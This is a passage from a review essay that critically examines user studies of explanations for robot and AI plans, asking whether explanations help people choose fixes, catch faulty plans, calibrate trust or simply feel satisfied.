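Context is the circumstance behind the failure, and history is the last action that worked.

The researchers recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded 10 who had made no mistakes on the first six failures, because they wanted to study non-experts. That left 13 to 15 people in each group. The measure was how much each person's F1 score rose from the first round to the second, so the results are not percentages of correct fixes. F1 combines precision and recall:

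F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If someone answers "the object is hidden" three times and is right twice, and no other objects were hidden, their precision is 2/3, their recall is 1, and their F1 is 0.8.

People whose explanation included context improved more at choosing the fix than people with no explanation (p = 0.007). The published test implies a Cohen's d of about 1, a large effect. People given context also improved more at naming the cause than people whose explanation left it out (p = 0.014), but Das and colleagues report no such difference between these two groups in choosing the fix. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that explanations with context led to significantly better choices of fix than explanations based on the action alone.

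There is less evidence that history helps. People whose explanation included history were better at choosing fixes than people with no explanation (p = 0.006), but they also had the rest of the explanation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history. In an analysis that included both factors, history had no significant effect on the choice of fix (p = 0.25).

Explanations helped most clearly with failures that people could not see, such as a fault in the robot's software. For these, people given both context and history improved significantly more at choosing the fix than people given no explanation (p = 0.044). For failures that were visible in the scene, no kind of explanation led to significantly better fixes.

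Since the groups differed only in what they read, this is good evidence that an explanation can cause people to choose better repairs. The choice was fairly easy, though, because "Because it is hidden" states the cause outright, and uncovering the object is then easy to think of. People also only suggested fixes and did not carry them out, and the robot never resumed its task.

Das and colleagues next trained neural networks to write the longest kind of explanation from the robot's own data. Ten networks, tested in an office that was not part of their training, produced exactly the right wording 82% of the time on average. Another 41 people then judged office failures with no explanation, explanations written by the researchers, or explanations from the best network. The researchers' explanations significantly improved people's choice of fix (p = 0.038), while the effect of the network's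 explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060).

The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and the researchers call them equally effective. However, the experiment had only 12 to 15 people per group, so it could have missed a sizable difference. The researchers also picked the best network by its score on the same twelve office failures that people judged, which favored the network. They don't report how people did when the network gave the wrong cause, although a wrong cause could easily lead someone to choose the wrong fix.

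### Naming the purpose of each step

A person may also have to correct a plan while carrying it out, because the advice they receive is sometimes bad. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, studied this with a game in which a chef prepares several meals and delivers each by a deadline. At every step, a computer adviser recommended the next action in one of three ways:

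| Type | Example, slightly reworded |
|---|---|
| Action only | Chop the tomato. |
| Causal | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad. |

A subgoal is a smaller goal on the way to the main one, here a particular meal. The causal version, the longest of the three, lists everything the action makes possible, but the player can't tell from it which meal the adviser intends.

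Three groups had an adviser that gave bad recommendations about 15% of the time. The researchers made each bad recommendation by replacing an action needed for one meal with a random action for a later meal. Three other groups had an adviser that was always right, and a seventh group had no adviser. Each group had 15 people, and the researchers warned them that the advice might be bad.

All three groups with the unreliable adviser followed most of its good recommendations. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad ones, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games. In that game, the published tests imply a Cohen's d of about 1 for subgoals compared with either the action-only or the causal version.

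The subgoal version suited this type of mistake very well because every bad recommendation was an action for the wrong meal, and the subgoal names the meal. If both the salad and the pasta need tomatoes and the salad is due first, "chop the tomato" looks harmless, but "chop the tomato for the pasta" looks premature. A subgoal would be less useful if the adviser worked on the right meal but wasted time walking between stations.

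Someone who avoids a bad action may still choose another bad one, so the researchers also added up the meal delays. In both games, people who saw subgoals from the reliable adviser had significantly less delay than people with no adviser. With the unreliable adviser, the causal version led to longer delays than the subgoal version. Everyone played a last game without advice, and the two groups that had seen subgoals had the shortest delays. They seem to have learned something about organizing a kitchen, which people who merely obeyed good advice would not have needed to do.

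Players had the same actions available whichever advice they read, so the experiment supports the claim that the explanations caused the difference in results, though the groups were small and it tested only one kind of mistake. Longer explanations were not necessarily more useful, since the longest version did worse than a shorter one that named the right meal.

### Revising goals that conflict

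Some plans disappoint people because no plan can meet all their goals. In iterative planning, a person chooses some goals, sees a plan that meets them, and then changes the goals and tries again. An explanation can show which goals the person would have to give up to meet others.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) illustrates this with a parent who values a child's sports match at 3 points, cooking dinner at 2 and shopping at 1. The match and the cooking are at the same time. A plan with cooking and shopping earns 3 points. If the parent asks why the plan leaves out the match, they are told that including it would mean giving up cooking. They can then replace cooking with the match and earn 4 points, the most possible. This is obvious with three goals, but less so when four or five goals conflict only in combination.

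*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) tested such explanations on six planning researchers, who had up to ten attempts to plan deliveries for two trucks with little fuel. The best possible score was 14. The three who could ask questions all reached a score of 9, after 6.3 attempts on average. Two of the other three used all ten attempts and had an average score of 8.5. The third gave up after five attempts, and including that person lowers the average score to 7.3. All six already knew the explanation method, so this was little more than a trial run.

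A much larger test followed in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), with 100 people in each of three settings: deliveries, a parent's afternoon and the work of a Mars rover. Half could ask why a plan left out a goal or why no plan was possible. The other half used the same program but could not ask these questions, so they had to find conflicts by trial and error. People had up to 30 minutes and earned a bonus for good plans. In an earlier round with 40 people per setting, reported in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021), the bonus rose in steps at 60%, 80% and 100% of the best possible score.

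The average score was higher with explanations in all three settings, but not always significantly:

| Setting | Sets of conflicting goals | p after 9 minutes | p after 18 minutes | p after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the delivery task, both groups started at about the same pace, but people without explanations stopped improving sooner. In the rover task, people without explanations caught up. Eifler and colleagues suggest that people needed more practice with the program in that task. The gap was indeed wider among those who had already used the program in another setting, but even in that smaller group it was not significant at the end (p = 0.40).

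Both halves of the participants could change their goals in the same way, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the explanations. It is weaker because the researchers removed people who could have asked questions but never did, and had no matching way to remove people from the other half. If the people removed were also less motivated, removing them would have raised the explanation group's average even if the explanations were useless.

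Fouilhé and colleagues then compared two ways of delivering this kind of explanation. They gave 131 people a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 sets of conflicting goals and a 15-minute limit. One group picked from a fixed list of questions and received answers built from templates. The other could type questions to a language model or choose from a few that it suggested. The model translated each question into a form the explanation program could use, then translated the result into everyday English.

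| | Templates (65 people) | Conversation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Questions asked, on average | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 1.2 points in favor of templates to 1.8 in favor of conversation, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. However, the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

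They needed half as many questions partly because one typed question could replace many. For example, asking whether any more goals would fit made the program check every remaining goal. People picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions, so knowing what to ask may have helped them as much as reading better answers. The two groups also saw different screens and menus.

Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions reached better plans (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation is promising for active users. It could also mean that more careful people both ask more and plan better. The experiment had no group without explanations, because the researchers relied on the earlier study to show that explanations help, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation improved plans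 on this harder problem.

### Asking people for better demonstrations

People can also correct a robot by showing it what to do. The robot infers how much each aim matters from the demonstrated movements, and it may learn too little about an aim that the person handled inconsistently in the first demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested whether naming such an aim leads to better corrections in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

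Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. They knew it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from people and electronics. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked to see the task. In another, it first showed how it would move. In the third, it always correctly named the aim it was unsure about, such as keeping away from the laptop, and asked the person to focus on that.

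The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of older ones and calculated how well the robot would behave. On a scale where the best and worst possible movements were 1 point apart, the robot's score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 after plain requests and by 0.016 after the robot showed its own movement. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

However, the program used a different calculation after an explanation. It treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named aim and the older ones mainly about the other aims. In the other two conditions, it treated all demonstrations alike. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike in the explanation condition too, its gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they used the explanation condition's weighting in all three, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p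 ≥ 0.183).

Merker and colleagues argue that the special weighting makes sense only after an explanation, because the robot can't otherwise assume that the person was attending to the named aim. This is a reasonable case for using the whole method, but the study doesn't show that explanations led people to give better demonstrations, since most of the gain depended on how the program used them.

The explanations did change what people paid attention to. Nearly everyone given one said they had emphasized the aim it named, while people who had watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. But the wording left people unsure what to do about that aim. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, and others showed the robot how to work safely nearby. A little more detail, such as "I may be passing too close to the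 laptop", would have ruled out one of these readings.

The researchers had also expected explanations to reduce workload, because people could concentrate on one aim. Average NASA-TLX scores were 28.1 after plain requests, 28.3 after the robot showed its movement and 25.6 after explanations, with no significant difference (p = 0.48). The paper's appendix describes a trend toward lower workload when the robot showed its movement, but that condition had the highest average. Everyone had to push the same arm through the same motion three times per task, so explanations could do little to reduce physical effort. With 12 people, the study could also have missed a modest drop in mental effort. Five people preferred the explanations, five preferred seeing the robot's movement, and two preferred the plain request.

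### Showing a robot's plan and letting people edit it

The experiments on robot failures, cooking and goals kept people's means of correction the same while the explanations changed. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tested a system in which both changed. A language model turns a typed request into a plan for two robot arms, and the user can watch the plan in a simulation before the real robot carries it out. Thirty-five people each did one kitchen task three times, such as setting a table or pouring two cups into a bowl, with a different version of the system each time:

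| Version | What people could see | How they could change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | The simulation | Reword the request |
| Plan only | The simulation and the main steps | Reword the request |
| Plan and editing | The simulation, the main steps and the small motions inside them, which they could play one at a time | Reword the request, add or reorder steps, or change positions |

The small motions add a lot of detail. In one participant's plan for setting the table, three main steps for picking up and placing objects contained 26 small motions.

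People rated the full version as more transparent than the version with no plan (4.77 vs. 4.34 out of 7, p = 0.026). They also felt more in control with it (3.50 vs. 3.15 out of 5, p = 0.007). But they did not complete significantly more of the task, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3 by checking three parts, such as whether the cup was in the right place. Usability ratings did not differ significantly either.

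The transparency score came from statements such as "The robot's behavior is predictable", but nobody tested whether people could predict it. People revised their plans an average of 6.9 times with the full version, compared with 3.7 with no plan and 3.8 with the plan only. They used the extra options, but the additional revisions did not lead to significantly better results.

Chance may have hidden a real benefit. Six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans, so someone could succeed or fail by luck. People also got better with practice, whichever version they used (the correlation between the order of the attempts and success was r = 0.34). And some people who had trouble placing an object kept rewording their request, although typing in a new position would have been quicker. They may not have realized that the editing tool would solve their problem.

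Participants also rated the full version as more work than the plan-only version, with NASA-TLX scores of 37.9 and 29.9 (p = 0.002). When each task was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant who did that task found editing unnecessary because the positions were already right.

Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to both see the plan and work with it, because the plan-only version was not rated significantly more transparent than the version with no plan. But the plan-only version was also not rated significantly less transparent than the full version, so the study doesn't establish how much the main steps help by themselves. The full version also added finer detail, step-by-step playback and editing all at once. Some participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand how the system had interpreted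 their request, and others liked being able to enter exact positions, so either could account for the higher ratings.

Two more versions would help separate these effects. One would show the small motions without allowing edits, and the other would let people edit the main steps without showing the small motions. Everyone should also start from the same faulty plan, such as one that puts the cup on the wrong side of the bowl. Researchers could then count how many people fix the fault, and the results would no longer depend on which plan the language model produced.

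## Trust ratings and the acceptance of faulty plans

In the kitchen experiment by Schroder and colleagues, people felt more in control without getting significantly better results. A longer explanation might create a more harmful gap by making people trust a plan more without helping them notice that it is wrong. A nurse who reads twelve actions, each with a sensible reason, might approve the hospital robot's plan more confidently than one who reads four steps, and still overlook the open tray. Several studies have found part of this pattern, but none has properly tested all of it on plans.

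### What would confirm the claim

A proper test would give people both sound and faulty plans and vary only the amount of detail in the explanations. The same people would rate their trust and accept or reject each plan before learning whether it was right. The explanations would also have to omit whether the plan was right, because otherwise people would not need to detect the errors themselves.

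Here are some invented results:

| | Sound plans accepted | Faulty plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 80% | 50% |
| Long explanation, if the claim is right | 90% | 60% |
| Long explanation, if detail helps | 95% | 35% |

If the claim is right, people who read the long explanation accept more plans of both kinds, but the gap between the columns stays at 30 points because they are no better at telling the plans apart. If detail helps them tell the plans apart, the gap doubles. A single trust rating at the end of the session could rise in either case, since people may also come to trust a system whose mistakes they can easily catch.

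Only the long version of the hospital plan mentions the open tray, while both versions show that the linen arrives before the medicine. A researcher could also largely decide the result in advance by using only one of these two kinds of fault.

### Explaining and revising a language model's plans

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured both the trust and the judgment of 30 people who assessed plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. The lead author is not the Chen who proposed the three transparency levels.

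Each participant worked with four planners in random order and saw two plans from each. One planner was a classical planner, which searches systematically for the shortest plan and was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o and were right half the time. Participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7, received further information, and rated their trust again.

For the classical planner and the plain language model, the only further information people received was whether the plan was right. The version with explanations also gave a reason, for example that the robot had failed to move a certain ball. With the refinement version, people picked one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote the plan from that line on.

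| | Trust before | Trust after | Correct judgments, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| Language model | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | Not significantly different from the plain model | Not significantly different from the plain model | 1.76 |
| Language model with refinement | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

People trusted the classical planner much more than the plain language model (p < 0.001 both before and after), so their trust partly followed how often the planners were right. Explanations improved people's judgments of the language model's plans (p = 0.020) but did not significantly change their trust, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

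It is also poor evidence that explanations help people detect errors. People accepted or rejected the plain model's plans before learning whether those plans were right, but judged the explained plans after reading an explanation that gave the answer. The published averages fit 29 participants, which would mean that 51 of 58 judgments with explanations were correct and the other seven went against the verdict people had just read.

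As in the experiments with unmanned vehicles, trust may have become better calibrated even though its average stayed steady. Ratings of the plain language model had a standard deviation of about 2.3 on the seven-point scale, so people may well have rated its right and wrong plans very differently. Chen and colleagues mention that explanations may help people calibrate their trust, but the averages they report combine both kinds of plan.

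Refinement seems closer to the claim, because trust was higher and accuracy lower than with the plain model. But neither difference was significant (p = 0.285 for accuracy). The trust ratings are also hard to compare. Before the second rating, people using the plain model learned whether its plan had failed, while people using refinement only saw a new plan. That alone could explain the higher rating. Refinement also lets people change the plan, which is different from explaining it in more detail. So neither explanation nor refinement fits the claim.

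### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

A larger experiment shows how readily people trust a detailed but flawed plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of steps, then carried it out in a simulation. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that was already old at the time.

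The researchers split people into four groups. One group left both planning and execution to the agent. Another could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, and a fourth could do both. Everyone answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who left everything to the agent:

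| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one main step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | No step to find the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | A last step that the agent had no action for | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. They seem to have trusted nearly any plan that looked reasonable.

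However, the researchers asked about the outcome but scored trust against the quality of the plan. They counted trust in the credit card plan as wrong, even though the payment usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as right, even though the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The low scores for trust in flawed plans therefore partly reflect how the researchers defined a good plan.

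The currency exchange is the clearest failure, because the original plan never produced the right result. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan listed both transactions in detail but put them under one main step. The system turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but anyone who forgot it would have seen nothing missing from the plan. A mistake in the content, such as the wrong amount of money, might have been easier to spot.

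Many people became suspicious once the agent had acted. In the same group, 11% distrusted the currency plan but 48% distrusted its result. A more detailed plan might not have made them suspicious sooner, since both transactions were already in it.

Editing did not help people judge the plans, and the share of correct trust judgments was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan but on average worsened the TV repair plan and all three sound plans. People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and felt less confident about the planning. Trust questionnaires at the end showed no significant effect of involvement in either planning or execution.

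He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being clearly structured and covering most of what the user had asked for. One participant praised the numbered steps for leaving less room for errors, and extra detail could create false trust in this way. Another called the plans "far, far too detailed". Everyone got the same kind of detailed plan, so the study can't show whether a shorter one would have earned less trust or made the flaws easier to find.

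### An assistant that reports its steps

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, found that people trusted an in-car assistant more when it reported its progress. Forty-five people sat in a model car and asked the assistant to plan trips, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane. Each person used two versions of the assistant, one that worked silently until it had a final answer and one that announced its steps and results along the way.

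In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. The reporting version said it had found the contact, then gave the address, checked the battery and looked for a charger. It finished with a short summary. The silent version gave most of this information in a longer message at the end.

People trusted the reporting version slightly more (p = 0.042), with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated its task load about 4 points lower out of 100 (p = 0.034), mainly because they were less frustrated. Mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. The clearest effect was on how fast the assistant seemed, although both versions took the same total time.

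The study did not measure error detection. Every response came from a script, the researchers planted no mistakes, and they told participants that the study was not about the AI's performance. Participants did rate the reporting version higher for "risk handling", but this was only their impression of how well they could detect and deal with risks.

The study also varied the timing of information more than the amount. The researchers had already set the level of detail with help from seven experts. Timing could help or hinder error detection. If the assistant found an old address, a driver who heard it early could object before the assistant planned the route. But the reporting version did not repeat the address in its final message, so a driver who was watching the road might miss it.

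In interviews, people said they wanted plenty of detail at first, less once the assistant had proved reliable, and more again for unfamiliar or important tasks. The reduction would save them time but come just when they had become complacent, a risk that Wright and colleagues raised for operators of reliable systems. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that researchers should judge progress in this field by whether drivers understand the system, rely on it appropriately and can act in time, none of which Kirmayr and colleagues measured.

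### Longer reasoning for right and wrong answers

The closest study to the test described above uses exam questions instead of plans. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Participants had finished high school but generally could not solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers.

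| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp distinction. People who read the full reasoning accepted more answers than people who saw no explanation, but the increase came entirely from right answers. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was the same as for people who read both sides. The study's measure of false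 trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest without any explanation (47%) and lower in all four other groups.

Comparing the summary with the full reasoning comes closest to varying only the amount of detail. With the full reasoning, people accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so even if the judgments were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 points. The extra detail could have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, made them more accepting in general, or had no effect.

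Two-sided arguments are still worth testing on plans, because people accepted wrong answers least often when shown them. The hospital robot could say that using the open tray reduces arm movement but may let the medicine warm up. That would help only if the system's model included the importance of temperature, which the original planner's model did not.

Wording can also change how well people detect errors without changing their trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and put one kind of error into the others.

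| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Trust fell most for the errors that people noticed most often. But about 60% of people did not notice when steps were missing. This is a concern for short plan explanations, which leave out steps on purpose.

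Park and colleagues found that confident wording, such as "without doubt", lowered the odds that people reported an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording, while trust stayed the same. Some of that drop could be fewer false alarms, because the calculation includes the sound chains. The study did not vary how much detail the chains contained. Even so, it suggests that trust ratings may be a poor check on whether an explanation is safe, because a change in wording could make people less critical without affecting the ratings.

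### Showing the situations that matter most

Some evidence suggests that a well-chosen explanation can improve both trust and judgment. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people how an agent acts in situations where its choice matters a great deal. They call a situation s critical if

max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t,

where Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of future reward, as in the tank game, and t is a threshold. Suppose a car can brake, swerve or carry on. If another car stops suddenly ahead, these actions might be worth 90, 30 and 0. The best is worth 50 more than the average. On an empty road they might be worth 86, 88 and 90, so the best is worth only 2 more than the average. With a threshold of 20, only the sudden stop is critical.

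In the main experiment, 60 people learned about two agents that steered a simulated car along a highway. One agent had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed almost equally often, but the less trained agent failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. One group watched each agent drive for a minute, another saw how each acted in random situations, and a third saw how each acted in ten critical ones. People then looked at new traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take over from each agent.

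Participants who had seen critical situations were significantly more willing to take over from the less trained agent than from the more trained one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no significant difference. Those who had seen critical situations were also less willing than the other groups to take over from either agent. Judging by their choices, they trusted the agents more overall and were better at telling them apart.

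The effect on participants' stated trust was less clear. They tended to rate the better agent higher, but the difference was not significant. The trust ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

This is good evidence against the idea that explanations can only make people more trusting. But the experiment varied which situations people saw, so it doesn't show that more detail would help. People also compared two agents instead of looking for the fault in one plan, and nobody had to take control in time to prevent a crash. The published test combines seven traffic situations, so it doesn't show whether people wanted to take over specifically where the weaker agent would have failed.

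An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 72 people and the video game Pong, shows one limit of the approach. People trusted an agent much less after seeing it make a wrong move in a critical situation (p < 0.0001). But their trust did not fall significantly when the set left out an important situation that the agent had not learned to treat as critical. As with the missing steps in the moral reasoning, people reacted less to an omission than to a visible mistake.

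### How trust and detection changed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found misplaced confidence in their web-browsing study. This is the best support for the claim, but the sample was small and the result is about confidence. In the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, detection improved but trust did not rise. The trust ratings after model reconciliation don't help settle the question, because every plan worked.

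Trust and error detection can therefore change separately, but no study has confirmed that adding detail to a plan explanation raises trust without changing error detection.

| Result | Study and change | Trust | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rose, detection unknown | Kirmayr and colleagues: reports during the task | Higher ratings | Not measured |
| Confidence rose, detection did not | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: requirements linked to the trace | More confidence in missed errors | Same number of errors caught |
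| Detection rose, trust did not | Chen and colleagues: explanation | No significant change | Better judgments, but people had read the verdict |
| Detection rose, trust did not | Wright and colleagues: short reason, first experiment | No rise | Far fewer wrong detours accepted |
| Both rose | Huang and colleagues: critical situations | Less willing to take over; ratings unclear | Better at telling two agents apart |
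| Neither clearly rose | Chen and colleagues: refinement | Higher, not significant | Lower, not significant |
| Neither rose | He and colleagues: editing the plan | No significant change | No improvement |
| Uncertain | Palod and colleagues: full reasoning instead of a summary | More answers accepted, within the margin of error | Slightly more wrong answers accepted, within the margin of error |
| Detection fell, trust did not | Park and colleagues: confident wording | No change | Fewer errors reported |

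## Self-reported understanding and preference compared with test performance

Many researchers also ask people whether they understood an explanation, whether it satisfied them, and which of several versions they prefer. Like trust ratings, these answers can miss what an explanation does. They show what people like, but they can differ from test results.

### What ratings and tests ask

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how far people feel they understand a system. Its scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy, how to use the system and when to trust it. Test questions, in contrast, have right answers that the researcher knows. The two test questions below are invented and use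 the hospital robot's twelve-action plan.

| Measure | Sample question | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | Do you agree that this explanation has sufficient detail? | "I agree strongly" |
| Forward prediction | The robot has loaded the linen and the medicine. Which ward will it visit first? | Ward 5 |
| Error finding | Is anything wrong with this plan, and if so, where? | The open tray in action 4, and the order of the deliveries |

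To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in the field which ones were essential. Many found the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confusing, and the final scale leaves it out. Two of the remaining statements raise an explanation's score for detail and completeness, but none directly lowers it for too much detail. Someone who found an explanation far too long could still strongly agree that it had sufficient detail.

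Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not quite statistically significant (p < 0.08). The final scale has a maximum of 40, so these volunteers probably used a different version. Because the bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong, the comparison doesn't show whether the scale can distinguish two sound explanations with different amounts of detail.

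### Explaining why a task is impossible

In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) studied what explanations people want when no plan exists. In their example, a user wants one taxi for herself and three friends, but new city rules allow only two passengers. A program can explain the problem by naming a necessary step that is impossible, here having three passengers in the taxi. It can also go through example plans and show where each one fails.

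Mechanical Turk workers read a conversation in which Alice asks Bob for a different delivery plan and Bob has to explain why that plan can't work, then chose the best of three explanations. The researchers ran two tests with different options and kept 39 responses from the first and 60 from the second.

| Explanation chosen | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only | 51% | 31% |
| Reason and one failed example | 44% | 44% |
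| Three failed examples, no reason | 5% | Not offered |
| One failed example, no reason | Not offered | 25% |

In the first test, a reported 94.8% of people chose a concise explanation, a figure that combines the first two rows. In the second test, 44.2% wanted both the reason and an example. About the same share had chosen that option in the first test, so the two results don't appear to conflict.

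The first test also doesn't show that people chose those explanations because they were concise. People may have rejected the long option because it didn't include the reason. A fourth option with the reason and three examples would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of the missing reason. In the second test, 75.4% chose an explanation that included the reason. Choosing at random would give 67%, and with 60 people the difference is not significant. Nobody had to use the explanations, for instance to judge whether another plan would also fail.

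### Simple and complex explanations

In Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Explainable agency*, people often preferred the longer version of an explanation. The explanations came from a program that uses facts and rules to draw conclusions, for example that a boat is fishing illegally or that fog is coming. The researchers shortened them by removing three kinds of content: trivial logical steps and repetition, the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, and background facts.

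The researchers analyzed answers from 111 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw six pairs of explanations side by side and rated both explanations in each pair on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. The more complex explanation generally got higher ratings, and in ten comparisons the difference was significant for all five statements.

However, restoring the trivial steps and repetition did not significantly raise any of the ratings, and 65% of people said the longer version added nothing helpful. People disagreed about the background facts. Some wanted to know the humidity when the program predicted an outbreak of asthma during a thunderstorm, but few needed to read that 35 degrees is more than 25. General rules were more popular because they showed how the facts fitted together. Five people with a defense background gave similar answers. One valued a rule defining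 "illegal fishing activities" because an activity can meet the legal definition without involving any fish.

Showing people both versions at once may have favored the longer one, because they could see what the shorter one left out. Someone who saw only the short version might not have noticed anything missing. Blom and colleagues also asked after each pair whether the longer version contained extra helpful information. They acknowledge that they measured preferences and not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

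### Asking for more detail

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues had 20 volunteers question a plan for warehouse robots. A volunteer could ask, for example, why the plan included a certain action, and a program would show a new plan without that action. For half the volunteers, the program also highlighted the differences between the two plans and their costs.

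The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without. The published p-value of about 0.0000001 seems to come from treating the 160 ratings, eight from each of 20 volunteers, as independent, which would overstate the strength of the evidence. Volunteers with the highlighting also asked more questions on average (5.1 compared with 3.7).

In written comments, people in the highlighting group asked for more explanation, though the researchers had invited such requests by asking what they expected from a good explanation. One wanted the program to explain "the rules for the plan", another wanted the logic behind each choice, and a third wanted every step explained. One volunteer reported "no problem understanding the plan thanks to the system", but the researchers had no test that could confirm this.

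### When people want a robot to explain itself

In Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, people were more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behavior surprised them more. Thirty-three people from universities read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one case, a user asks it to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher before picking up the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level.

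Participants then rated six explanations of each action:

| Content | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The action | 1.5 |
| The overall goal | 1.6 |
| The circumstances that mattered most | 4.4 |
| Those circumstances and a redundant action | 4.1 |
| Many of the robot's beliefs | 3.9 |
| Many of the robot's intentions | 3.3 |

For the dishwasher, the relevant circumstance is that the robot can't open the door while holding the cups. People rated this kind of explanation highest, and adding a redundant action lowered the rating slightly. These results agree with those of Blom and colleagues more than the labels "simple" and "complex" suggest. In both studies, people liked information that connected an action or conclusion to its reasons, and gained little from repetition or obvious facts.

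The researchers chose the important circumstances themselves, which is easier for six invented scenes than for a robot at work. They also described only surprising actions. A faulty plan can look ordinary, and a robot that explains itself only when people are surprised would then not mention the fault.

### A preference that reversed

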